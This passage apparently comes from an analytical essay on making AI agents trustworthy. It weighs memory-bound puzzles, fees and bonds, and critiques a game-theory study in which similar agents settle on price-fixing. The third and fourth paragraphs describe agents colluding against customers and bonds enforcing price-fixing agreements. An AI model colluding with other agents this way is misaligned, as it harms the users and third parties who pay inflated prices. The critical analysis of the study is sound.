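Puzzles favour people with fast computers. Making the puzzle depend on how quickly a computer can read its memory narrows the gap between cheap and expensive machines, because memory speed varies less than processor speed. In tests described in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, a 233-megahertz television set-top box took only about four times as long as a workstation whose processor ran at 13 times the speed. However, someone with a thousand computers can still solve a thousand times as many puzzles as someone with one.

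Fees and bonds are open to a similar objection. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining, although letting them in would cost the community almost nothing. A bond of 80 excludes an honest agent whose owner can't deposit that much, even though the agent's expected loss is only 1.60. A rich owner can post the bond easily, but it can still deter them, because an owner who hardly notices losing 100 will also hardly notice gaining 20.

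Agents that can trust each other can also collude, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may do so against their users or third parties. In one of their games, two competing sellers each set a price between 2 and 5. Standard theory predicts that the sellers will undercut each other until both charge 2. Under the researchers' own theory of similar players, if the similarity is above two thirds, the only stable outcome is for both to charge 5. The researchers count this as successful cooperation because they add up only the sellers' gains, although customers would pay two and a half times as much as they would at a price of 2.

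Bonds could also help sellers fix prices. Two sellers could each deposit 100 and agree that whoever undercut the other would lose the deposit. A system meant to make agents keep their promises to customers would therefore need rules about which promises its judges may enforce.
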